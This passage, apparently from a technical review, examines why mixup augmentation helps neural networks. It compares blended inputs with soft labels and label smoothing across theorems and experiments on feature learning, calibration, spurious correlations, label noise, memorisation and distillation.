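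The midpoint between a cat and a dog has the label ½ cat, ½ dog, so the loss is lowest when the two logits are equal. A linear model that uses only the first feature of each class can't keep them equal, because it predicts "cat" when the cat's first feature is stronger than the dog's and "dog" otherwise. The logits can match on every midpoint only if the model gives both features of each class the same weight, because the amounts of the two features, β and 1−β, always add up to 1.

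The same mismatch helps the model learn the lagging feature. Suppose there are two classes, and the model has a weight of 50 on each class's first feature and zero on the second. Under hard labels, the prediction for almost every cat is already certain, and the average upward push on the second cat feature (the negative of the gradient) is about 0.00015. On cat-dog midpoints it is about 0.03, and the first feature gets an equal downward push. The model gives the cat too low a probability at midpoints where the cat has little of its first feature, and hence a lot of its second. For k classes, Chidambaram and colleagues proved that the push on a lagging feature is at least of order 1/k² under midpoint mixup, whereas under hard labels it can shrink towards zero as the leading feature grows.

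With a random λ, a linear model can no longer reach the lowest possible loss on every blend, because its logit gap is linear in λ while the ideal gap is ln(λ/(1−λ)). Chidambaram and colleagues still expected the best available model to weight the features about equally. For linear classifiers and unlimited data, this follows from the averaging argument in the watermark-and-ears example. Replacing β with its mean of one half lowers the average loss unless the logit gaps do not depend on β, and a model with equal weights produces exactly those averaged logits.

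In a linear model, however, hard labels eventually lead to equal weights too, since the maximum-margin solution has to classify cats with β = 0.1 as well as cats with β = 0.9. The two methods differ in the main theorems, which concern a two-layer convolutional network and inputs made of many patches. A few patches contain the two features of the correct class, again with strengths that add up to a constant. The others contain weak features of other classes, which together can make a linear classifier fail. A feature counts as learned if the network still classifies an image correctly with the other feature blanked out.

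Gradient descent learns exactly one feature for almost every class when trained with hard labels (Theorem 4.6), but learns both features of every class when trained with midpoint mixup (Theorem 4.7). Under mixup, the lagging feature's gradient is very small at first, because the units' output scales with the eighth power of a weak signal, but it is large enough for the feature to catch up in polynomial time. Neither theorem shows a difference in ordinary test accuracy, since one feature is enough to classify everything in this data. The benefit would appear only if test images lacked a feature that the training images had.

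The half-and-half label is essential to this proof because no confident prediction can satisfy it, but mixing the inputs may not be. Plain label smoothing gives every cat the same target logit gap. If the model uses only the first feature, cats with little of it fall short of the target. These cats have the most of the second feature, so training again pushes the second weight up. The best linear model under label smoothing also gives both features equal weight. The theorems compare midpoint mixup only with hard labels, so whether this carries over to the nonlinear network is an open question.

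The experiments have the same gap. Chidambaram and colleagues attached a second image to every training image as extra colour channels. For each class, the second image always came from one particular other class, so it predicted the label just as well. They multiplied the real image by a random γ between 0 and 1 and the attached image by 1−γ. In testing, the extra channels were blank. The table gives the test errors of an 18-layer residual network, averaged over five runs:

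| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, no mixing | 16.55% | 27.77% | 69.28% |
| Midpoint mixup | 14.84% | 22.29% | 53.61% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 9.66% | 18.52% | 53.42% |

Mixup helped the networks use the real image. But the scaling by γ and 1−γ builds in the theorem's assumption that the two features compensate for each other, and without a label-smoothing run, the experiment can't show whether the mixed inputs were necessary. The choice of spurious feature also mattered. When Chidambaram and colleagues replaced the attached images with random synthetic patterns, the training error fell to zero immediately and test errors were close to chance. This matches the planted-feature tests, in which mixup did not protect against a perfectly consistent artefact.

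### Common and rare features

In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) examined features that differ in frequency. For example, most cows in a training set may be brown and a few black, and flipping or cropping an image doesn't turn one into the other. In their data model, each image has one patch that contains its class's common feature with probability 1−ρ or its rare feature with probability ρ. Some of the other patches contain faint copies of either class's common feature, and the rest contain random noise.

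A network trained on hard labels learns the common features first. It then has to fit the images with rare features, either by learning the rare feature or by memorising each image's noise. Theorem 4.1 sets ρ, the fraction of images with a rare feature, to about n^(−3/4) for n training images. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, 10,000 images would include ten with a rare feature. The network's response to the rare feature would grow at a relative rate of 0.001 per unit of training time, compared with 0.01 for the noise in each of those ten images, so the network would fit them by memorising their noise. On a new image with a rare feature, the prediction then depends on the faint copies of common features and is wrong nearly half the time. The theorem gives a test error of at least ρ/2.01.

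Mixup changes this by putting both features into the same patch. The units in this network square their input. Suppose a unit for "cow" has a response of 1 to brown and 0.01 to black. In an unmixed picture of a black cow, the unit's output is 0.01², and the derivative with respect to the response to black is 0.02. If a blend puts 70% brown and 30% black into one patch, the output is (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.01)² and the derivative is 0.42. The strong response to brown now helps the response to black grow. Zou and colleagues proved that, at some point in Mixup training, the test error is close to zero (Theorem 4.2).

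Soft labels contribute almost nothing to this boost. Brown and black cows belong to the same class, so their blend has a hard label. Blends across classes could do harm by linking black cows to the common feature of horses, but these effects cancel early in training, when the network predicts about one half for each class. A blend of 70% horse and 30% black cow has a "horse" target of 0.7 and pushes the "horse" output up by 0.2. With the proportions reversed, the target is 0.3 and the push is −0.2. The effect on the link between the two features also depends on the product of their shares, which is 0.21 in both cases, so the two effects cancel. They would still cancel with harder or softer labels, as long as the two targets stayed symmetric around one half.

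This calculation implies that a model should learn the rare feature just as well when inputs are blended only within each class. But when Zhang and colleagues first tested mixup, blending within classes did not help as much as blending across them. The mechanism is probably real, but it cannot fully explain why mixup works on images.

Zou and colleagues also tested whether labels must be mixed in the same proportion as inputs. They trained 18-layer residual networks and VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, using a mixing weight λ for the inputs and a separate weight g for the labels. In one version, λ and g were random and independent. In another, g was 1.5 − λ, so an even blend got a hard label and an almost unmixed image got a label that was nearly half wrong. A third version used fixed values of 0.7 and 0.8. Every version clearly improved on ordinary training, and some did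 as well as mixup or better. These results are strong evidence against the idea that mixup works by making the network linear between examples, but not against label smoothing as an explanation, because the average label weight was 0.75 or 0.8 in every version with mixing.

### Stopping mixup early

The rare-feature proof covers only the early part of training, while the outputs are still small. If the benefit arises then, it should be possible to switch mixup off later without losing it. In the data model, the network retains a rare feature it has learned after the switch, because ordinary training never weakens the response to it. In a simulation with 300 examples, a tenth of them with rare features, switching mixup off after 10,000 of 20,000 steps did not weaken the response to the rare feature and strengthened the response to the common one.

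On CIFAR-10, Zou and colleagues switched mixup off after 50, 125 or 150 of 200 epochs. The loss on the original training images then quickly fell almost to zero, so the network ended up very confident on hard labels, but test accuracy did not suffer. Without other augmentation or weight decay, stopping mixup at epoch 125 gave substantially higher accuracy than using it throughout. With crops, flips and weight decay, stopping at epoch 150 was better than using mixup throughout for all four networks tested, especially the simpler LeNet and VGG16.

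These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that soft labels help by keeping the final logits small. Soft labels may still have influenced which features the network learned during the first 125 epochs. An experiment that switched off only the mixed inputs, or only the soft labels, would separate the two effects.

### Agreement with the low-variance theorems

The theorems in *For Better or For Worse?* show that soft labels lead linear models to use low-variance features, which seems to contradict the results above. The difference lies mainly in what stays constant within a class:

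| Data model | Constant within a class | Varies within a class | Steadiest prediction uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark and ears | The watermark | Visibility of the ears | The watermark alone |
| Midpoint mixup | Total strength of both features | Strength of each one | Both, equally |
| Common and rare features | Presence of one of the two | Which one is present | Both |

In the midpoint model, the strength of each feature has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.23. When one is above its mean, the other is below it by the same amount, so their sum has no variance. *For Better or For Worse?* likewise notes that, in this model, mixup learns several features when doing so makes the predictions less variable. A preference for low variance can thus lead a model to learn one feature or several. At least in the linear case, the midpoint theorem would fail if a watermark that never varied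 were added, because a model could then fit every target with the watermark alone.

The variance argument is incomplete for common and rare features. To give brown and black cows the same logit, a network needs something that distinguishes black cows from horses. In a finite training set with many more dimensions than examples, the noise in each picture can do this, so the network could fit every soft label by memorising. The low-variance theorems avoid this problem because they concern only the optimum for unlimited data. In the proof by Zou and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the network learns the rare feature or the noise faster, and mixing inputs helps it learn the rare feature sooner.

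The papers also use different hard-label baselines. *For Better or For Worse?* compares soft labels with hard labels plus weight decay, while both feature-learning papers use hard labels alone as the baseline.

### Correlations that mixup leaves in place

A model that learns every available feature is only partly protected against a spurious one, because it still uses that feature. Ordinary mixup does not weaken the spurious correlation. Suppose two classes of digits are equally common, and colour matches the class in 80% of images. With colour and class coded as +1 or −1, their correlation is 0.6. Blending random pairs shrinks their covariance and both variances by the same factor, so the correlation is still 0.6 after blending.

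In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) reach a similar conclusion using mathematics from Landau's theory of phase transitions in physics. They classify training methods by how they affect a small weight on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in some environments, such as some of the hospitals that supplied the data. Some methods compare environments and penalise features whose relation to the label changes between them. Mixup makes no such comparison, so they group it with ordinary training as a method that does not suppress shortcuts in a controlled way.

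Their simplest model gives a feature the weight (|a| − μ)/m, or zero if |a| is below μ. Here a is the feature's covariance with the label, m is its mean square and μ is the strength of weight decay. As with ridge regression on centred data, mixup at α = 1 makes weight decay effectively 1.5 times as strong, so the weight becomes (|a| − 1.5μ)/m. Mixup can therefore remove a weak feature, but it treats stable features and shortcuts alike, and a strong shortcut survives. The theory assumes the model can already use the features, so it does not address whether mixup helps a network discover a rare one.

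### Selective mixing across groups

If the training data include group labels, one can choose pairs so that the correlation disappears. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed LISA, which uses two rules. One blends images of the same class from different groups, such as a red 3 and a green 3. The other blends images of different classes from the same group, such as a red 3 and a red 8. For two colours, two classes and a symmetric distribution of λ, colour and label are uncorrelated under either rule.

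The table gives accuracy on the worst group. Besides the coloured digits, the data sets are photographs of water birds and land birds, usually against matching backgrounds, celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, and online comments that mention demographic groups. Upweighting gives rare groups more weight, and GroupDRO concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss. The last column is calculated from the others.

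| Data | Ordinary training | Upweighting | GroupDRO | LISA | Share of LISA's gain that upweighting also achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 73.3% | 90% |
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 90.6% | 89.2% | 95% |
| Celebrities | 47.8% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 89.3% | 86% |
| Comments | 56.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 72.6% | 80% |

LISA had the best result on three of the four data sets, but upweighting, without any mixing, accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) offers an explanation. Choosing pairs by class and group also changes how often each kind of image appears in training. If a class has 80 red images and 20 green ones, the first rule pairs every red image with a green one and every green image with a red one. The 200 images in these pairs include 100 of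 each colour, so the colours are balanced even without blending. The second rule balances the classes within each colour in the same way.

This would also explain why opposite selection rules can both work. In the experiments in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, the improvement correlated closely with how much selection moved the training distribution towards the test distribution. If this explanation is right, selective mixup should fail when selection moves the two distributions further apart.

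The shares in the table only roughly measure the resampling effect, because upweighting and selective pairing do not produce exactly the same balance. A cleaner test would be to train a model on LISA's pairs without blending them. LISA's remaining advantage over upweighting, between 1 and 7 percentage points, may come from the blending.

Soft labels cannot explain all of that advantage. For the online comments, Yao and colleagues used only the first rule, which blends examples within a class and so gives every blend a hard label, and LISA still beat upweighting by 3.4 points. They also used only this rule on five data sets where the test data came from new domains, such as different hospitals. On the three image data sets in the table, they used both rules equally often. When they tried each rule alone on those data sets, the second, which produces soft labels, worked slightly better than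 the first.

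## Experiments on accuracy, confidence and memorisation

Mixup changes inputs and labels together, so researchers can attribute its effect to the soft labels only if they also train networks with only one of these changes. Zhang and colleagues did this in the original paper, using an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They ran every version at two strengths of weight decay, because mixup worked better with the weaker one and ordinary training with the stronger. The table gives the median test error over the last ten epochs, at the best ε where they tried several.

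| Training | Error, weight decay 0.0001 | Error, weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.53% | 5.18% |
| Label smoothing | 5.25% | 5.02% |
| Mixed inputs, hard label of the nearer image | 5.17% | 5.72% |
| Mixed inputs with label smoothing | 4.98% | 5.06% |
| Mixup | 4.24% | 4.68% |

With each method at its better weight decay, mixup lowers the error of ordinary training by 0.94 percentage points. Label smoothing lowers it by 0.16, mixed inputs with hard labels by 0.01, and mixed inputs with label smoothing by 0.20. An error of 5% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so only mixup's gain is clearly larger than chance variation. This is good evidence for mixing inputs and labels together, and specifically for labels that depend on which images are blended.

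Uniform smoothing gives most of the removed probability to classes that appear in neither image. In the later experiments by Zou, Cao and colleagues, all of it went to the class of the other image in the pair, and some of their networks matched mixup even though the label weight differed from the mixing weight. Together, the two experiments suggest that the label should include both classes in the blended image but need not match their exact proportions.

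The failure of mixed inputs with hard labels in the ablation is consistent with the hard-label form of mixup having the same expected loss as mixup itself. That form uses the label of the image with the smaller share in a quarter of draws at α = 1, which keeps the average label equal to the mixed one. The ablation always labelled a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog as "cat". The average label then jumps from one class to the other at the midpoint, and a model minimises the loss by being certain on both sides of the jump. The ablation therefore shows that the average label should change gradually between two images.

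Zhang and colleagues also blended the activations inside the network instead of the pixels. At the weaker weight decay, the error was 4.44% when they blended before the first residual block and 5.95% when they blended before the fourth. They mixed the labels as usual in both cases, so the soft labels cannot account for the difference.

### Blending without averaging pixels

In *Improved Mixed-Example Data Augmentation*, Summers and Dinneen (2018) tested 13 other ways to combine two images. Most do not average pixels. One, for example, joins the top of one image to the bottom of the other, with a label that reflects their shares of the area. The table gives average errors over three runs of an 18-layer residual network.

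| How the images are combined | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 5.4% | 23.6% |
| Each pixel from one image at random | 5.7% | 26.0% |
| Each row from one image at random | 4.6% | 22.8% |
| Top of one, bottom of the other | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixup | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Patches in a 2 × 2 grid | 4.1% | 21.4% |
| Top-bottom and left-right combinations, then mixup | 3.8% | 20.5% |

Zhang and colleagues had suggested that mixup works by making the network behave linearly between examples. The patches did as well or better without averaging, so linear blending is not necessary.

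These results also count against label smoothing as a sufficient explanation. Choosing each pixel at random from one of the two images gives almost the same distribution of soft labels as mixup. It also gives the same average inputs, and therefore the same shrunken examples in the analysis by Carratino and colleagues. Yet a network trained this way did worse than one trained without mixing. The two methods differ in the noise around the average input. Summers and Dinneen suspected that the fine-grained patterns created by choosing pixels at random make it harder for the network to learn local detail.

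The ranking of the better methods is less certain. In this experiment, mixup's error on CIFAR-100 was 1.3 points higher than in the original paper, and changing the weight decay removed 0.9 points of that difference. Every version also mixed the labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether good blends would work with hard labels.

### Soft labels and calibration

There is more direct evidence that soft labels explain mixup's effect on confidence. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* lists both soft labels and mixup among its calibration methods. The main evidence comes from *On Mixup Training*, in which Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues trained networks on five image datasets and three text datasets. For text, they blended the vectors that represent words. Mixup, label smoothing and the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues generally improved calibration over ordinary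 training, and mixup usually improved it most.

They also trained networks on blended images with the hard label of the nearer image, as in the original ablation. This did not improve calibration as full mixup did, so the labels matter for calibration. The success of plain label smoothing suggests that soft labels alone provide much of the benefit. The control cannot show whether matching the labels to the blending proportions also helps.

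The improvement depends strongly on α. These are the results for an 18-layer residual network, where the moderate α was 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.12% | 0.023 | 78.28% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, moderate α | 96.16% | 0.019 | 79.57% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 0.100 | 79.54% | 0.091 |
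| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.51% | 0.089 | 79.08% | 0.066 |

At α = 1, accuracy was almost the same as at the moderate setting, but calibration was much worse than with ordinary training because the network had become underconfident. If a network's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by b and softening lowers its confidence by s, the gap becomes |b − s|, which is an improvement only if s is less than 2b. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a gap of only about 0.02, so even mild softening could overshoot. The CIFAR-100 network of Müller and colleagues started with a much larger calibration error, which left more room for label smoothing to help.

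On ImageNet, mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing for a 101-layer network but not for a 50-layer one. Its accuracy was about 0.4 points higher than the other methods'. Soft labels therefore seem to explain more of mixup's effect on calibration than of its effect on accuracy.

*Pushing Boundaries* (2024) instead attributes the better calibration purely to the geometry of the last layer, which arranges the activations for blends so that confidence follows λ. This arrangement is probably real, but the network learns it by fitting labels that contain λ. The geometry is therefore hardly an alternative explanation to the labels, and the result supports the combination of blended inputs and blended labels.

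### When mixup should improve calibration

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) proved in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* that the benefit depends on the ratio of parameters to training examples. Their simplest model has two balanced classes, y = ±1. Each input x has p coordinates and is Gaussian with mean ym and variance σ² in each coordinate. The classifier estimates m by m̂, the average of yx over n examples, and uses the logit 2m̂·x/σ².

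This logit would be right if m̂ were exact. For a given m̂, the score m̂·x has mean ±m̂·m and variance σ²‖m̂‖², so the correct logit is

2(m̂·x)(m̂·m) / (σ²‖m̂‖²).

The classifier's logit is too large by a factor of ‖m̂‖²/(m̂·m). Estimation error adds about σ²p/n to ‖m̂‖² but hardly changes m̂·m, so this factor is roughly

1 + σ²p/(n‖m‖²).

With many parameters per example, the classifier is overconfident. With few, it is already close to calibrated.

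In this model, mixup replaces m̂ with the average product of mixed input and mixed label. With balanced classes, this multiplies m̂ by the average of λ² + (1−λ)², which is 2/3 at α = 1, so all logits shrink by a third. If ‖m‖ = σ and there are two examples per parameter, the original logits were 1.5 times too large, so shrinking them by a third corrects them exactly. With a thousand examples per parameter, they were only 0.1% too large, and mixup makes the classifier underconfident. The theorems generalise this pattern. For some mixing distributions, mixup improves calibration when p and n are comparable, but any fixed distribution makes it worse when p/n is small enough.

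In the theorems' model, blending the inputs and keeping the nearer hard label multiplies m̂ by 3/4 at α = 1, and so does label smoothing with ε = 0.25 on unmixed inputs. Either change would reduce overconfidence, so this effect in the theorems is not specific to soft labels. On Mixup Training found that blending the images without the labels did not bring its networks the same benefit. The likely reason is that the theorems' classifier only computes an average, whereas a network trained on hard labels can keep increasing its logits to lower the loss.

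Experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 agreed with the main prediction. At α = 1, mixup reduced calibration error in wide or deep networks but could increase it in small ones. Whether mixup improves calibration thus depends on how overconfident the network would be without it, which fits the results for different values of α.

### Calibration after rescaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, chosen on held-out data. It corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence without changing which class has the highest probability. In the Gaussian model, mixup at α = 1 is equivalent to temperature scaling with a constant of 1.5, so all of its benefit there could be added after training.

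According to *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023), *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* found that mixup can degrade the calibration of real networks once temperature scaling has been applied. Temperature scaling uses a single constant, which can correct the average level of confidence but cannot restore lost information about which predictions are reliable. The proposed remedy, MIT, generates two sets of mixed examples and derives their correct labels. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had also reported that mixup sometimes degraded calibration, and proposed an additional loss to correct it.

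These findings are consistent with a benefit from soft labels before rescaling. They suggest that much of this benefit is a general reduction in confidence, as the label-smoothing account predicts, which is easy to obtain in other ways.

### Unfamiliar images

A classifier should also be less confident on images that belong to none of its classes. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on STL-10, which has ten classes, and tested how well its confidence separated familiar images from ImageNet images of other classes. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence score than a random unfamiliar one. The area was 83.3% with mixup and 80.6% with ordinary training. When images of pure noise replaced the ImageNet images, it was 95.9% and 73.3%.

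Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, found that mixup instead made unfamiliar images much harder to detect on CIFAR and ImageNet. They attributed this to mixup networks giving uncertain predictions everywhere, including on familiar images. Lower confidence on unfamiliar images is useful only if confidence on familiar ones falls less. These broader tests deserve more weight than the earlier experiment, which covered a single network and data set.

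RegMixup adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss on unmixed images instead of replacing it. This improved accuracy and, in most cases, uncertainty estimates on shifted and unfamiliar data. Essentially the same mixture of losses made Wu and Williamson's MixupMP ensembles less underconfident. Since hard labels on the original images improved the results, the benefit of mixup does not require soft targets for those images. This favours blended inputs with matching labels over label smoothing.

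### Confidence in wrong answers

Label smoothing has a further weakness on misclassified examples. Compared with a hard label, it adds the term

ε(z_y − z̄)

to the loss, where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z̄ the average of all K logits. This equals ε/K times the sum of the gaps between z_y and each logit. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues pointed out that when a wrong class has the higher logit, its gap is negative, so the term falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

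Training on the full loss still corrects the mistake, but less strongly. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit is p_y − 0.91, compared with p_y − 1 for a hard label. A misclassified example has p_y of at most one half, so the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises the correct logit.

Zhou and colleagues trained DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet without mixup to measure the effect on accuracy. Ordinary training reached 74.21% and label smoothing 75.91%. Keeping only the part of label smoothing that uses gaps to lower logits gave 75.98%, while keeping only the part that uses gaps to higher logits gave 73.63%. Their replacement, MaxSup, penalises the highest logit instead of the correct one and reached 76.12%. Removing the harmful part, the gaps to higher logits, therefore improved label smoothing's accuracy by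 only 0.07 percentage points here, although that part may matter more for confidence.

Mixup has a narrower version of the same term. For a blend with weight λ on the first image, the soft label adds (1−λ)(z₁ − z₂) to the loss for the first image's hard label, where z₁ and z₂ are the logits of the two classes. This term can raise confidence in the second class, which is present in the blended image, but not in a third class. One would therefore expect this weakness to carry over to mixup only in part, but testing that would require comparing the two methods on misclassified images.

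### Training with corrupted labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether mixup stops a network from memorising wrong labels. They replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and compared mixup with ordinary training and dropout. The table shows the best setting they found for each method. A high training error on the replaced labels is good because it means the network did not learn them.

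| Labels replaced | Training | Test error, best epoch | Test error, last epoch | Training error, intact labels | Training error, replaced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ordinary | 12.7% | 16.6% | 0.05% | 0.28% |
| 20% | Dropout | 8.8% | 10.4% | 5.26% | 83.55% |
| 20% | Mixup, α = 8 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 2.27% | 86.32% |
| 50% | Ordinary | 18.8% | 44.6% | 0.26% | 0.64% |
| 50% | Dropout | 14.1% | 15.5% | 12.71% | 86.98% |
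| 50% | Mixup, α = 32 | 11.3% | 12.7% | 5.84% | 85.71% |
| 80% | Ordinary | 36.5% | 73.9% | 0.62% | 0.83% |
| 80% | Dropout | 30.9% | 35.1% | 29.84% | 86.37% |
| 80% | Mixup, α = 32 | 25.3% | 30.9% | 18.92% | 85.44% |

Ordinary training memorised nearly every wrong label, while mixup learned few of them. Dropout avoided learning them about as well as mixup, without soft labels or blended images, but mixup fitted the intact labels much better. At 80% corruption, combining the two methods lowered the final test error further, to 24.8%.

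The best α was far above the values that work on clean data, so the network rarely trained on an image close to its original form. It could still learn the original labels from the blends, as the networks of Chidambaram and colleagues did on clean data at even larger α. When some labels were corrupted, the network learned the intact ones and mostly failed to learn the wrong ones. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis that blends of real examples are easier to learn than blends with random labels.

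The experiment did not include label smoothing, so it cannot separate the effect of the soft labels from that of the mixed inputs. Soft labels can contribute, since label smoothing also reduced the memorisation of wrong labels in experiments by Lukasik and colleagues, but how much they contribute within mixup is unknown.

### Over-training

Mixup can produce misleading labels of its own. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained residual networks for up to 1,600 epochs, much longer than usual. On CIFAR-10 without other augmentation, the test error of an 18-layer network trained with mixup began to rise after about 200 epochs, even though the training loss kept falling. The test error did not rise under ordinary training, but it was higher than with mixup until about epoch 400. With less training data, the rise under mixup began earlier.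 With crops and flips, it came much later but still appeared in runs of up to 7,000 epochs on a tenth of the data.

Ordinary runs rarely reach a low mixup loss, because the loss cannot approach zero. For two different classes and α = 1, the entropy of the mixed label averages 1/2. With ten balanced classes, nine pairs in ten have different classes, so the lowest possible loss is 0.45.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to label noise. If the true relation between inputs and labels is curved, a straight average of two labels is wrong for the blended input. They analysed this in a regression model with fixed random features. Gradient descent first moves the weights towards the correct solution, but the effect of the wrong labels accumulates. In one direction of weight space, suppose the correct weight is 1, training starts from 0, and noise shifts the final weight by 0.5 up or down with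 equal probability. When a fraction u of the initial distance remains, the average squared error is

u² + 0.25(1−u)².

It falls from 1 at the start to 0.2 at u = 0.2, then rises to 0.25. Stopping early is better than minimising the loss completely.

Their theorem gives an upper bound of this shape, so a U-shaped error curve is plausible but not proven. The link to image classification is weaker still. They call a blended image's label noisy if the class with the larger share isn't the image's most probable true class, but a blend of a cat and a dog has no observed true label to check against. The distances that Chidambaram and colleagues measured also suggest that blends rarely collide directly with a third class.

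As the theory predicts, switching from mixup to ordinary training at a suitable epoch prevented the decline, while switching too late did not fully undo it. This agrees with the early-stopping experiments of Zou, Cao and colleagues. Both the early benefit and the later harm seem to come from the combination of blended inputs and their labels. Label smoothing alone would not produce this kind of error, since it never assigns labels to new inputs.

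When Thulasidasan and colleagues trained mixup networks for 1,000 epochs, calibration error showed no upward trend. Over-training can apparently reduce a network's accuracy without making it overconfident.

### Memorising individual images

A network may also memorise images whose labels are correct. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* by giving each CIFAR-100 training image a second label, chosen at random from 10,000. They trained an extra output layer to predict these labels from the network's second-to-last layer, without affecting the network itself. The random labels are unrelated to the images' content, so predicting them requires features that identify individual images.

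Accuracy on the random labels fell as α increased, but it was still substantial at α = 10, where most blends are close to even. Label smoothing, dropout and weight decay also reduced this accuracy. Soft labels can therefore reduce memorisation without blended inputs, which supports label smoothing as one possible cause of mixup's effect. No experiment combined blended inputs with hard labels to measure what the inputs contribute.

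Part of the decline under mixup may also come from how it was measured. Becker and colleagues blended the random labels along with the images, so the extra layer had a harder task during training even if the network's features were just as specific. In their main experiments, they checked for a similar problem by freezing the network and training a new layer. The same check on the mixup networks would show how much their features changed.

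Reducing memorisation did not always improve accuracy. When Becker and colleagues penalised correct predictions of the random labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, the same penalty left training accuracy unchanged but lowered test accuracy. They suggest that memorising individual images is useful when a data set has few examples of each kind. Near-duplicates between the training and test sets of CIFAR-100 also explain part of the loss. Reduced memorisation is therefore a doubtful explanation for mixup's accuracy gains on CIFAR-100, whichever part of mixup causes the reduction.

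### Distillation with blended images

Distillation is another way to separate the effect of blended inputs from that of soft labels, because the student learns from soft labels even without mixup. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) trained a small MobileNet on the predictions of four larger teachers and blended images only for the student. On CIFAR-100, the student's targets were the teacher's predictions for each blend, and the loss did not include the mixed labels. The table compares this with ordinary distillation.

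| Teacher | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, blended images | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, blended images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 82.83% | 86.30% | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.75% | 85.80% | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| ResNet152V2 | 81.97% | 84.10% | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 79.63% | 81.10% | 0.031 | 0.036 |

Blending raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points, although the student had soft labels both with and without it. This is good evidence that mixed inputs add something to soft labels. The reason may be specific to distillation, however. Each blend is a new input for the teacher to label, so the student gets more information about the teacher's function than it could from the original images.

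The teachers' predictions were often far from mixup's labels. For even blends, the mean of ConvNeXt-Large's predictions for the two separate inputs diverged from its prediction for the blend by about 3.65 on average. An even split between two classes diverges by the same amount from a prediction that gives one of them more than 99.9%. ConvNeXt-Large still produced the best student, so with a strong teacher, the labels of blends need not change in proportion to the inputs.

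The evidence on calibration is less reliable. Medina and colleagues state that blending improved calibration at every temperature, but their results for ConvNeXt-Tiny contradict this. They also report that mixup distillation reduced overconfidence by an order of magnitude compared with a baseline student, whose calibration error on CIFAR-10 they give as 0.107. However, the baseline's accuracy of 96.35% and average confidence of 98.63% allow an error of at most about 0.05. The reported baseline error on ImageNet, 0.127, is also impossible because it is smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, 0.159.

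The comparisons between students do not depend on these baselines. On ImageNet, the students of three teachers had calibration errors of about 0.04, while the student of the fourth, ConvNeXt-Tiny, had an error of 0.194. ConvNeXt-Tiny was the least accurate and worst calibrated teacher, with a calibration error of 0.152. Blended inputs can therefore improve accuracy, but confidence still depends heavily on the source of the soft labels.
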